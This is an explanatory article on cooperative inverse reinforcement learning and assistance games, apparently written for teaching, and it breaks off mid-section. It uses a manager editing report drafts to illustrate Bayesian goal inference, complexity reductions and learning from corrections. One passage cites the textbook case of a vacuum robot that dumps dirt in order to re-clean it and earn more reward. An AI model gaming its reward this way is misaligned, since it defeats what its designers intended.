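# How a human and an agent learn a task together through repeated interaction: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and iterated intervention

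## Why a goal is worked out over repeated exchanges

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person pursue a goal that the machine does not know at first. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues set it up as a game between a human and a machine in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The machine is the *agent*, though many papers call it the robot or the assistant. Both players are scored by how well things turn out for the human, but only the human knows how that is measured. Researchers now more often call these games *assistance games*, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms.

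The model is based on a common situation in which a person asks for something without saying everything they want, the agent makes an attempt, the person corrects it, and the agent tries again with a better idea of the goal. In the standard model, only the agent learns about the goal, because the human knows it fully from the start. Real people are often less sure of what they want, so the model needs extensions to cover cases where the human and the agent both learn the goal.

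### One report, three drafts

A manager asks an agent, here a program that runs on a language model, for a report on whether her company should move offices. A manager might want a short report so she can decide before a meeting, or a thorough one so she can defend the decision to a board. This manager wants a short one but doesn't think to say so.

The agent's first draft is eight pages long and contains a history of the present lease, about a page on each of three sites, a table of costs, and the sources of the figures. She deletes the history and asks for another version. The agent can conclude little from that one deletion, because the history would have been cut both by a reader in a hurry and by a thorough reader who had negotiated the lease herself.

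The second draft omits the history but is otherwise much the same. She deletes the explanation of where the figures came from and shortens the section on each of the three sites to a paragraph. Someone who planned to face a board would be unlikely to delete the sources, so it now seems doubtful that she wants a thorough report. The agent sends a third draft of two pages, with the cost table filling half a page. She deletes only one repeated sentence and goes to her meeting.

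### What a single instruction leaves open

"Keep it short" would probably have saved her two rounds, and an explicit instruction works better for a preference this simple. But length is only one of many things she might have mentioned. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) define *underspecification* as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. To test how well language models fill the gaps, they drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, put some of them into each prompt and checked the output against the rest. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, such as a reminder about visas that matters only for trips abroad, the share was 22.9%.

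Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones guessed better, so the shares are probably higher today. But conditional requirements are also the ones a person is likely to forget, because the condition has not come up yet. Writing everything down did not solve the problem either, since accuracy fell by as much as 19% as Yang and colleagues added more requirements to the prompt.

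A user can state a priority and still leave its meaning open. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two report-writing agents, one on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth and others to resilience, and 21 of the 24 reports with such a priority focused on it. When the priority was growth, the OpenAI reports that ranked the companies weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic reports that ranked them went by how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet. Both readings of the request were defensible, but they led to opposite conclusions, and no agent asked what the user meant by growth. The study is small (six runs for each agent and prompt), and the agents differed in tools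 and settings as well as in model, so it doesn't show which company's model interprets users better.

An agent that guesses wrong can still recover if it revises its guess when it gets new information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction at once to 65% with the instruction in pieces. The models tended to give a full answer too early and keep relying on it after it proved wrong.

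Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that many different intentions can produce the same words, so even a larger model cannot recover from the text what the user left out. Guessing what a typical user would want is then a reasonable first move. This seems right about the early guess, but it does less to explain why the models stuck to it, since in the failed conversations the simulated user had revealed every piece of the request by the end.

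People sometimes leave a preference out of their instructions because they haven't formed it yet. The manager had no view on whether a two-page report has room for a cost table until she saw a two-page report. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found a similar problem among people grading the output of language models, who needed criteria to grade but had to grade some outputs before they could put their criteria into words. Two participants first wanted every name in a list to be a proper noun, then settled for most after seeing what the model produced. The study calls such changes *criteria drift*. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reasonably questions the term, since people may be changing their standards or may only be reacting to the particular outputs they saw. The difference matters to an agent because, if the manager kept the table because this one was unusually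 clear, she has not expressed a general liking for tables.

Drafts also take effort, most of it from the human. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* that the user has to read a flawed response, notice the problem and use a turn to explain it. An agent can predict many corrections from the conversation so far and make them itself before it shows the user anything. Repeated exchanges are worth the effort when only the human has the answer.

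### Reading a goal off a choice

Research on assistance takes its terms from the theory of sequential decisions. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the current text of the report. An *action* is anything either party can do next, such as drafting a section or deleting one. The *reward* is a number for how good an outcome is to someone. For this manager, two clear pages score higher than eight. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "if a section runs over a page, summarise it". The agent's *belief* is the probability it gives to each possible goal, given everything it has seen. It might start with equal probabilities for "short" and "thorough" and, after the third draft, give nearly all the probability to "short".

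When a designer writes down a reward for an agent to maximise, the result often goes wrong in ways the designer did not foresee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead starts from a person's behaviour, assumes that it is optimal or nearly so, and works back to a reward that would explain it.

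As with the first deletion, the drawback is that a choice that fits one goal usually fits others. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified this *degeneracy* as a key issue for the method. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action then scores the same. More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about the person's optimal behaviour, a point Stuart Russell had made in 1998.

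So an agent that watched the manager delete the history of the lease from ten similar reports would learn almost nothing after the first. The second round was useful because it gave her a different choice, which a hurried reader and a thorough reader would make differently.

### Interventions and the cycle they form

An *intervention* is any human act that changes what the agent is doing, such as editing a draft, pushing a robot's arm aside, taking over the controls or pressing a stop button. The manager's original request is not an intervention, because the agent had not yet begun. Leaving a paragraph untouched is not one either, although it may be evidence of what the person prefers. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) instructs a model to infer a writer's preferences from the changes the writer made "or not made".

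However, how far an agent can treat silence as approval depends on the person. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) distinguishes a strong user, whose edits reflect every preference at once, from a weak user, who fixes a couple of things per round and ignores the others for now. Both want the same final text, but the drafts approach it slowly with the weak user, and an agent that assumed this user approved of every unedited sentence would draw false conclusions.

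*Iterated intervention*, which is not an established technical term, describes the cycle in the office example: the agent acts, the human intervenes, the agent revises its belief, and the agent acts again. Roboticists have studied the same cycle with physical interventions. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a robot that learns from a push uses it to change the rest of its current motion and to do better on later attempts. The person also learns, by watching how the robot behaves afterwards. Similarly, when the second draft omits the history but keeps the long site descriptions, the manager can tell that the agent registered her cut but has not yet grasped why she made it.

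One correction is enough in simple situations, but people often need several. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li and Canberk (2021) argue that these corrections may make sense only together. Earlier methods either treated each physical correction as independent or waited until the task was over to consider them as a group. In the paper's tests, users conveyed their goals best when the robot reasoned over the sequence during the task. Likewise, in the manager's two rounds of cuts, dropping the history is ambiguous by itself but much less so alongside the deletion of the sources.

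### From watching a person to playing alongside one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in using IRL to learn a person's reward from their behaviour and then having the agent act on it. The first is that the agent would adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that learned from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee would then want coffee for itself, which doesn't help the person. This is easy to fix by giving the agent one fixed objective, to maximise reward *for the human*, which it gets better at as it learns what the human wants.

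The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person is doing the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who makes a cup of coffee as quickly as possible while a robot watches teaches it little about making coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are, and demonstrate what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under guidance. IRL allows for none of this because it treats the robot as a silent observer of an expert at work.

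The manager could likewise have rewritten the first draft herself in ten minutes and filed it. Cutting it in stages, perhaps with "too long" in the margin, takes more of her time now but spares her the same cuts next month. This is worthwhile only if the agent will do more work for her, so a model that treats each choice in isolation cannot explain it. CIRL can, because the two players share a reward over the whole game. This gives the human a reason to teach and the agent a reason to learn, without the designer having to add either as a separate aim.

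The idea of an assistant that must discover its user's goal is older than CIRL. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* at a conference in 2007, and Fern and colleagues published a fuller account under the same title in 2014. They model assistance as a sequence of decisions, which they call a hidden-goal Markov decision process, where the assistant sees the state and all the user's actions but not the goal. The user and assistant take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. After each of the user's actions, the assistant revises its estimate of the goal.

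In one test, twelve graduate students moved through a grid of rooms to fetch an object while the assistant tried to open the right doors for them. The assistant saved them just over half their actions. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. A more practical test used 810 recorded requests to open or save a file in one of 226 folders. When a predictor recommended folders once per request, a simulated user was left 1.319 clicks from the target on average. When it made new recommendations after each response, the average fell to 1.2344, or about 6% fewer clicks. This gain is modest, as one would expect when the first guess is usually close.

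The two models differ in how they treat the human. Fern and colleagues give the user a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, and assume that the user is unaware of the assistant's presence and beliefs. The assistant can then treat the human as a part of the environment to be predicted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the human a player, who chooses actions partly for their effect on what the agent will believe. In the hidden-goal model the manager edits as she would if nobody were watching, but in CIRL she may delete a section she finds acceptable to show the agent that length matters to her.

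This freedom makes a deletion harder for the agent to interpret, because a deletion no longer has a fixed meaning. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the agent's new belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action the agent observed. To interpret the missing section, the agent needs some idea of what the manager would have cut if she had wanted something else.

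## The game that describes a human and an agent pursuing one goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. In a Markov game, what happens next depends only on the present situation and the players' current actions. The payoffs are identical because the two players share the same reward.

### The parts of the game

The definition has eight items. The last column of the table fits them to the manager and her report.

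| Item | What it is | In the office example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Every text the report could have |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Delete a section, shorten it, accept the draft |
| Aᴬ | The agent's possible actions | Write a section, cut one, add a table |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | How an edit changes the text |
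| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | "Short" and "thorough" |
| R | The reward for each combination of state, actions and θ | How useful a two-page draft is to someone who wants a short report |
| P₀ | The prior: the probability of each starting state and θ | Half of all managers want a short report |
| γ | The discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 | How much less a good draft is worth if it comes late |

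The *reward parameter* θ is the hidden quantity that determines what the human wants. Both players know the formula R, so θ is the only thing the agent doesn't know about the goal. If it learned θ, it could work out the reward for any draft.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so slow learning reduces the total discounted reward. If γ is 0.9, a reward in the second step counts for 0.9 times as much as the same reward in the first, and one in the third step counts for 0.81 times as much.

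Nothing in the definition singles out interventions. Each one is simply a member of Aᴴ, if the designer has included it.

### One step, and then the next

Before play starts, chance picks a starting state and a value of θ according to P₀. The human sees θ and the agent doesn't, although both know P₀. Then, in each step:

1. Both players see the current state.
2. Each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the reward that R gives for the state, the two actions and θ.
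4. Each sees what the other did, and T determines the next state.

In this version the players act at the same time. The manager and her agent take turns, but the same definition can represent this if each player does nothing while the other moves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human acts first in every step and the agent sees her action before it responds.

The reward counts towards the agent's objective, but the agent does not observe it. Its policy takes only past states and actions as input, so the agent cannot infer θ from the rewards its actions produce. Some later versions relax this restriction. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the assistant sees the reward after each round, though it cannot tell what reward another action would have produced.

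At the fourth stage, play returns to the first stage with a new state and a better-informed agent. In each round, the text of the report changes, the players act, and the agent revises its belief. Chance picks θ only once, so the goal stays the same and evidence from separate rounds accumulates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent starts by giving "short" and "thorough" a probability of 50% each. It assumes that the manager would delete the history of the lease with probability 0.6 if she wanted a short report and 0.5 if she wanted a thorough one. When she deletes it, the probability of "short" rises only to 55%. The agent assumes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 for deleting the sources of the figures, so when she then deletes those, the probability of "short" rises from 55% to 88%. The second update starts from the result of the first, so the agent doesn't need to go back over the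 earlier draft.

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. The human's policy may depend on θ and the history so far, while the agent's may depend only on the history. Because the players share a reward, each policy pair has a single value, which is the expected total discounted reward when the starting state and goal are drawn from P₀. An *optimal policy pair* maximizes this value.

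### From two players to one planner

Finding such a pair looks very hard at first. When a single decision-maker can see the whole state, the problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). If part of the state is hidden, it is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). If several decision-makers share a reward but each has their own observations, it is a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP). A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP, the hardest of these three classes.

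In a result that dates from 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compared how hard the three problems are to solve over a limited number of steps. An algorithm can solve an MDP in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Solving a POMDP in polynomial time is probably impossible, and exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more decision-makers, a polynomial-time solution is provably impossible, and an exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 5, exponential growth might mean 2⁵ = 32 operations, whereas doubly exponential growth would mean 2³², or over four billion.

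The difficulty comes from private information. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of two robots that push a box together, each with its own sensors and little time to communicate. A planner has to specify in advance what each robot should do after every sequence of observations it might make, while the other robot acts on a different sequence.

A method from control theory helps when the players have a lot of information in common. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, imagine a *coordinator* that sees only what all the players see. The coordinator doesn't know their private information, so instead of a single action it gives each player a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know.

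Their smallest example has two controllers, each choosing between two actions. Both see a common signal, each also sees a private one, and every signal has two possible values. Each controller can therefore face four combinations of signals, which gives it 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies and the pair 256. The coordinator can handle each value of the common signal separately, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value, or 32 in all. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's best strategy is as good as the controllers' best, because every strategy in one system has an equivalent in the other with the same expected cost. They also show that the coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP, even over many steps.

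In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator helps only to a limited extent because the hidden state must include each player's private history of observations, which can get longer with every step. A CIRL game has only one piece of private information, the human's knowledge of θ, and it never grows. Theorem 1 in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper is based on this fact. For any CIRL game, there is a POMDP with one decision-maker and |S|·|Θ| hidden states (the number of world states times the number of possible goals) in which a policy can match the total reward of any policy pair in the original game. With 1,000 possible drafts and two possible goals, the POMDP has 2,000 hidden states, regardless of the number of editing rounds.

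A corollary is that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the agent's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the human's depends only on these and θ itself. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains everything in the history that matters for playing well. If two conversations lead to the same draft and the same 88% belief, the same next move is optimal in both, even if the manager made different cuts along the way.

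The human's policy also depends on the agent's belief, so she has to be able to work out what that belief is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* explains that she can do this in the model because both players know the prior and she has seen every action and state that the agent has seen. A real manager makes a much rougher estimate when she thinks "it must have realised by now that I want this short".

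The reduction also requires both players to see the state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which the human and the assistant may each see only part of it, and notes that these games are computationally equivalent to two-player Dec-POMDPs. An agent that searches through files the manager never opens is playing such a game, so the reduction doesn't apply.

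### Why the smaller problem is still large

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the reduced problem may still be very hard because the coordinator has many more actions to choose from. It doesn't know θ, so instead of a single action it has to choose a *decision rule* for the human, such as "delete the sources if you want a short report, and correct a figure if you want a thorough one".

With five human actions and two goals, there are 5 × 5 = 25 such rules. With ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. The coordinator must also choose the agent's action, so if the agent has five actions, there are 48,828,125 combinations to consider at every step. In general, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴬ| combinations. Exact POMDP methods work poorly with large sets of actions, and ten is a small number of possible values for a preference that an assistant must learn.

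Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle by using the fact that the human knows θ as well as everything the agent knows. Their method modifies *value iteration*, which plans backwards from the last step. At each step it considers *conditional plans*, which specify what the agent does now and how it will continue after each action the human might take, for example "cut the history, and if she then deletes the sources, shorten everything else". A *Bellman update* calculates a plan's value from the already calculated values of its possible continuations.

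Once the agent's plan is fixed, the expected value is a sum with one term for each goal, weighted by the probability of that goal. What the human would do if she wanted a short report affects only the "short" term, and what she would do if she wanted a thorough one affects only the "thorough" term. So the best decision rule is the one that picks the best action for each goal separately. For a state s, a goal θ and a plan that starts with agent action aᴬ, the new update is:

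value(s, θ, plan) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) · value(s′, θ, rest of the plan after aᴴ)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and in this version the reward depends only on the state and θ. With ten goals and five human actions, the planner compares 50 values for each state and plan instead of evaluating 9,765,625 rules. Malik and colleagues prove that the policy is still optimal and that the update cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor on the order of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

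They tested this on a cooking game. A human wants one of several recipes and the agent doesn't know which. At each step, both players can prepare one unit of an ingredient or wait, and they earn a reward of 1 only if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, these were the average times to find the agent's optimal policy:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Malik and colleagues' update |
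|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.158 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times faster. Three human actions and three goals would give a speedup of only 27 times for a single step. The total was presumably much larger because each plan the method avoids would have produced many more plans at the next step. Adding ingredients made the problem harder for both methods than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours.

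The same change improved approximate solvers, which can handle bigger games but don't guarantee an optimal solution. One of these, PBVI, evaluates plans only at a selection of beliefs. In an hour, the standard version reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three or four ingredients but scored 0 with five, while the modified version reached the maximum with up to seven. Another, POMCP, estimates values by simulating many possible continuations. With four ingredients and four recipes, the standard version averaged 0.429 after 30,000 simulations and the modified version averaged 0.631. The spreads were wide (0.183 and 0.221), so this comparison is less decisive than the timings. One of the solved games had about 10¹⁰ states, which is large for a POMDP but tiny compared with the number of possible texts for a report.

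The update also works when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' optimal pair assumes that the human always picks her best action, but Malik and colleagues can replace the maximum in the formula with any rule that gives the probability of each action from its value. One common rule treats the human as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that she picks better actions more often but sometimes errs. The planner then finds the agent's best policy for working with her.

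Even when the human's policy is easy to compute, there can be too many agent policies to search. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies this problem in a simpler game, where each round consists of one human action and one response by the agent. The human's policy picks an action for each goal, and the agent's policy picks a response to each human action. With ten goals and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Here too the planner can pair each agent policy with the human's best reply to it, which leaves only 5⁵ = 3,125 agent policies to search. But if the human had 20 actions instead of five, there would be 5²⁰ agent policies, or about 95 trillion.

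No shortcut avoids this growth completely. The paper proves that unless the complexity classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best pair's reward in the long run. This holds even if a central planner chooses both policies, so the difficulty comes from the amount of computation, not from the players misunderstanding each other. However, this limit is for the worst case, and the paper also gives efficient algorithms that reach the 63%.

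Some games can be much easier to solve. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, planning over beliefs is still too slow to do while a person waits, even after the 2018 improvement. The paper identifies a class of games in which each goal has its own signal, which the human can use without any loss. Finding an optimal pair of policies for such a game takes computation proportional to |Θ|·|Aᴴ|·|Aᴬ|, which is 250 for ten goals and five actions for each player. Other researchers have given up exact solutions and trained neural networks to handle very large sets of goals.

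### What the model takes for granted

The theorems rest on assumptions that an actual office would often break.

The game assumes that the human knows θ and acts with no doubt about it, even if she can't put it into words. A manager who has to see a cost table to find out what she thinks of it has no settled θ for the agent to discover. The set Θ must also include what she wants. If it contains only "short" and "thorough" but she cares about tone, the agent can become very confident in a wrong answer.

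θ does not change. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the reward also depends on the state. "Brief before a meeting, thorough before a board" can be a single value of θ if the state records who will read the report. The assumption does rule out a manager who comes to prefer longer reports over the years. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows a new θ in every round, provided that the whole sequence is fixed before play starts and doesn't react to what the players do. A manager whose taste changes because of the drafts she reads is therefore outside that model as well.

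Both players know the same prior, which the agent needs to form a belief and the human needs to predict that belief. If the manager thinks the agent starts with no opinion when it is already 90% sure that people want thorough reports, she will expect one deletion to teach it what will take several.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair of policies as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. They distinguish finding this pair from "solving" the game, and concede that programming both players to follow it is clearly infeasible, though it might help in training people to be better teachers.

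The coordination matters because a game can have several optimal pairs. Suppose the manager can mark a section with a star or an underline. A star could mean "expand" and an underline "cut", or the reverse, and either agreement works perfectly. But if she follows one and the agent follows the other, it will do the opposite of what she wants every time. Two players who keep adjusting to each other may also settle on a poor pair. If she marks sections at random, the agent does best to ignore the marks, and as long as it ignores them, she gains nothing by marking more carefully. Nayyar and colleagues call such a pair *person-by-person optimal* because neither player can do better by changing alone, even though a better pair exists.

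Malik and colleagues measured what happens when one player departs from the optimal pair of policies in a simulated cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. When both players followed the optimal pair, they always made the right dish. If the human instead chose her actions as though she were working alone, the same agent succeeded 74% of the time, and only 36% if she also made Boltzmann-style errors. Changing the agent's policy did less damage. A human who followed the optimal policy still succeeded every time with an agent that expected her to act as a perfectly rational person working alone, and about 75% of the time with an agent that expected her to work alone and make errors. In this game, most of the benefit depended on the human's behavior, which designers can't program.

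Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study that they call very preliminary. Ten of the twelve participants had a technical background. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one that computed its policy from the CIRL game and one that used ordinary IRL. Across all the tasks, the CIRL robot's advantage in success was marginal (p = 0.08), and it was clearly better only on the hardest problem, which had five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the CIRL robot. The study is also limited because the instructions told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", so part of the agreement was in place before they started.

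## What an intervention tells the agent

When the manager deleted the history and then the sources, the agent updated its belief by Bayes' rule. If b(θ) is the probability the agent gave to a goal θ before it saw the human's action a, its new probability is:

b′(θ) = P(a | θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · b(θ′)

P(a | θ) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with goal θ would do a. The sum runs over every goal θ′ in Θ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An action that is equally likely under every goal leaves the belief unchanged.

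### How likely a person is to do something

To get the likelihoods, the agent needs a model of how people choose. The Boltzmann model gives an action this probability:

P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′; θ))

Q(a; θ) is the value of action a if θ is the goal, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could have taken. The *rationality parameter* β determines how closely her choices follow these values. If β is 0, she picks at random regardless of her goal, so her actions carry no information about it. As β grows, the probability that she picks the best action approaches 1.

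Suppose the agent adds a paragraph that the manager didn't ask for, and she can cut it or keep it. The numbers here are invented. If she wants a short report, cutting the paragraph is worth 1.39 more to her than keeping it, and with β = 1 the formula gives a probability of 0.8 that she cuts it. If she wants a thorough report, cutting it is worth 0.85 less than keeping it, and the probability is 0.3. If the agent starts out 50% confident that she wants a short report, one cut raises its confidence to 73%. With β = 2, which assumes that she chooses more carefully, the two probabilities would be 0.94 and 0.15, and the same cut would raise its confidence to 86%. An agent that overestimates how carefully people choose will become confident too quickly.

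Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give one justification for the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They assume that a person settles for choices that are, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann model is the maximum-entropy distribution that fits this description, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β.

Even a perfectly rational person can leave the agent unsure. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes and each have one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she would always do this if she wanted the first shape and half the time if she wanted the second. If the robot's probability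 that she wants the first shape was b before her move, it is now 2b/(1 + b), and increasing β cannot raise it further.

If b was below one third, the new belief is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human could not have prevented this, because a block on top would have been wrong too.

The ceiling exists because the robot assumes, as in IRL, that she acts as she would if building alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as finding the agent's best response to a fixed human policy. A robot that expects her to choose actions partly for what they reveal can do better.

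### Two cuts and a paragraph left alone

Suppose the agent adds three unrequested paragraphs to the report, and the manager cuts the first two and leaves the third. With the same invented probabilities, its belief changes as follows:

| What she does | Probability if she wants "short" | Probability if she wants "thorough" | New belief in "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| Cuts the first addition | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
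| Cuts the second | 0.8 | 0.3 | 88% |
| Leaves the third | 0.2 | 0.7 | 67% |

The last row shows that not intervening is also evidence, and in this example it is stronger evidence than a cut. A reader who wants a thorough report is 3.5 times as likely to leave an addition alone as one who wants a short report, while a reader who wants a short report is 2.7 times as likely to cut one. After two cuts and one paragraph left alone, the agent is therefore less sure that the reader wants a short report than it was after the first cut.

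However, this holds only if she read the third paragraph. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she stopped before reaching it and so would have left it alone whatever she wanted. The probability of no cut is then 0.6 for "short" (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) and 0.85 for "thorough" (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), and the belief falls only from 88% to 83%. If the agent knows that she had already gone to her meeting, the belief should stay at 88%. The cuts still count fully as evidence, because she can't object to a paragraph she hasn't read. So an agent that doesn't know whether anyone is watching should learn much less from silence than from corrections.

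The table's figures also hold only if each cut is separate evidence. Suppose the first addition was a chart and the second was a paragraph explaining it. Once the chart is gone, almost any reader would delete the explanation, so the second cut has about the same probability under both goals, and the belief should stay at 73%. An agent that treats the second cut as independent will count the same evidence twice and raise the belief to 88%.

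An agent can also learn the wrong thing if it treats linked corrections as separate. Li and Canberk tested this with two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong part of a table. Nine participants had to redirect the arms without stretching or squeezing the bag, but they could push only one arm at a time. The best available first push moved one arm towards the right place but distorted the bag a little, and the next push moved the other arm and restored the bag's shape. When the robot interpreted each push independently, it inferred from the first that the bag's shape didn't matter.

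The robot had three possible rewards to choose from, so a random guess would have been right 33% of the time. It identified the right reward 31% of the time when it interpreted each correction independently, 53% when it compared its original path with the final corrected one, and 82% when it interpreted the whole sequence, though accuracy varied a lot between participants.

The sequence method scores the robot's path after every correction, gives earlier paths less weight, and subtracts the effort the person spent. A goal becomes likely if the person's corrections scored nearly as well as the best sequence they could have made for that goal. In a simpler simulated task with one robot, the final path alone was about as informative as the sequence, because people could correct almost everything they wanted.

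### Demonstrations, comparisons and stops

The manager can do many things besides cutting a paragraph. Jeon and colleagues show that the same likelihood formula covers most of them if the designer specifies two things. One is the set of options the person was choosing from, which is often implicit. The other is a *grounding*, which translates each option into something the agent could do, so that the agent can calculate that option's reward. The table applies their scheme to the office example.

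| What the manager does | What she could have done instead | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: writes the report herself | Write any other report | The report she wrote |
| Correction: edits a passage | Make any other edit | The draft with her edit carried through to the rest |
| Comparison: picks one of two drafts | Pick the other draft | The draft she picked |
| Stop: cancels the job halfway | Let the agent finish | The unfinished draft, with nothing more added |

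When the manager stops the agent partway through a report, the agent can infer something from her choice. She could have done nothing and received the finished draft, so she evidently preferred half a report to the one the agent was about to produce. The agent therefore has strong evidence against its plan, but it learns little about what she would have liked instead.

What the agent can learn depends on how the options differ. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a grid that contains a rug. The person may care about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a destination. If she compares two routes that both reach the destination, the robot learns nothing from her choice about whether she cares about getting there. It can't learn this from a correction either, because every corrected route ends in the same place. It can learn it from a demonstration, because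 she could have shown a route that went somewhere else. In their experiments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

To combine different kinds of feedback, the agent multiplies their likelihoods, each with its own β, which again requires the signals to be independent once the goal is known. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes another practical difficulty with such combinations. The robot must either have prior information about the tasks the person might have in mind or use reinforcement learning to find the best motion.

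The agent can also learn from which kind of intervention a person chooses. If the manager cancels the job when she could have edited the draft, she presumably thought the draft was beyond repair. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a *meta-choice* and model it with the same formula, treating the kinds of feedback as the options.

The scheme's weak point is that the agent has to guess the implicit options. Suppose the manager is reading on her phone and can delete text but not rewrite it. If she deletes a clumsy paragraph, an agent that assumes she could have rewritten it will conclude that she objected to its content. The formula will give a precise answer even though it relies on an option she didn't have.

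### Learning from a push

In robotics, a correction is often a physical push. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table and someone pushes the arm down. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence about θ. Many controllers treat it as a disturbance instead. The arm gives way, then returns to its original path as soon as the person lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the task is over.

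Their robot judges a path by its *features*, such as the speed of the arm or its distance from a person. θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum of the features minus a penalty for the human's effort. The robot should ideally keep a belief over all possible weights and plan with it, but this is a POMDP that it cannot solve while the arm is moving. So it uses a simpler procedure:

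1. It plans the best path for its current estimate of θ.
2. When the person pushes, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path she wants.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths and adjusts the weights by the difference.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

The update in the third step is:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (Φ(path she wants) − Φ(planned path))

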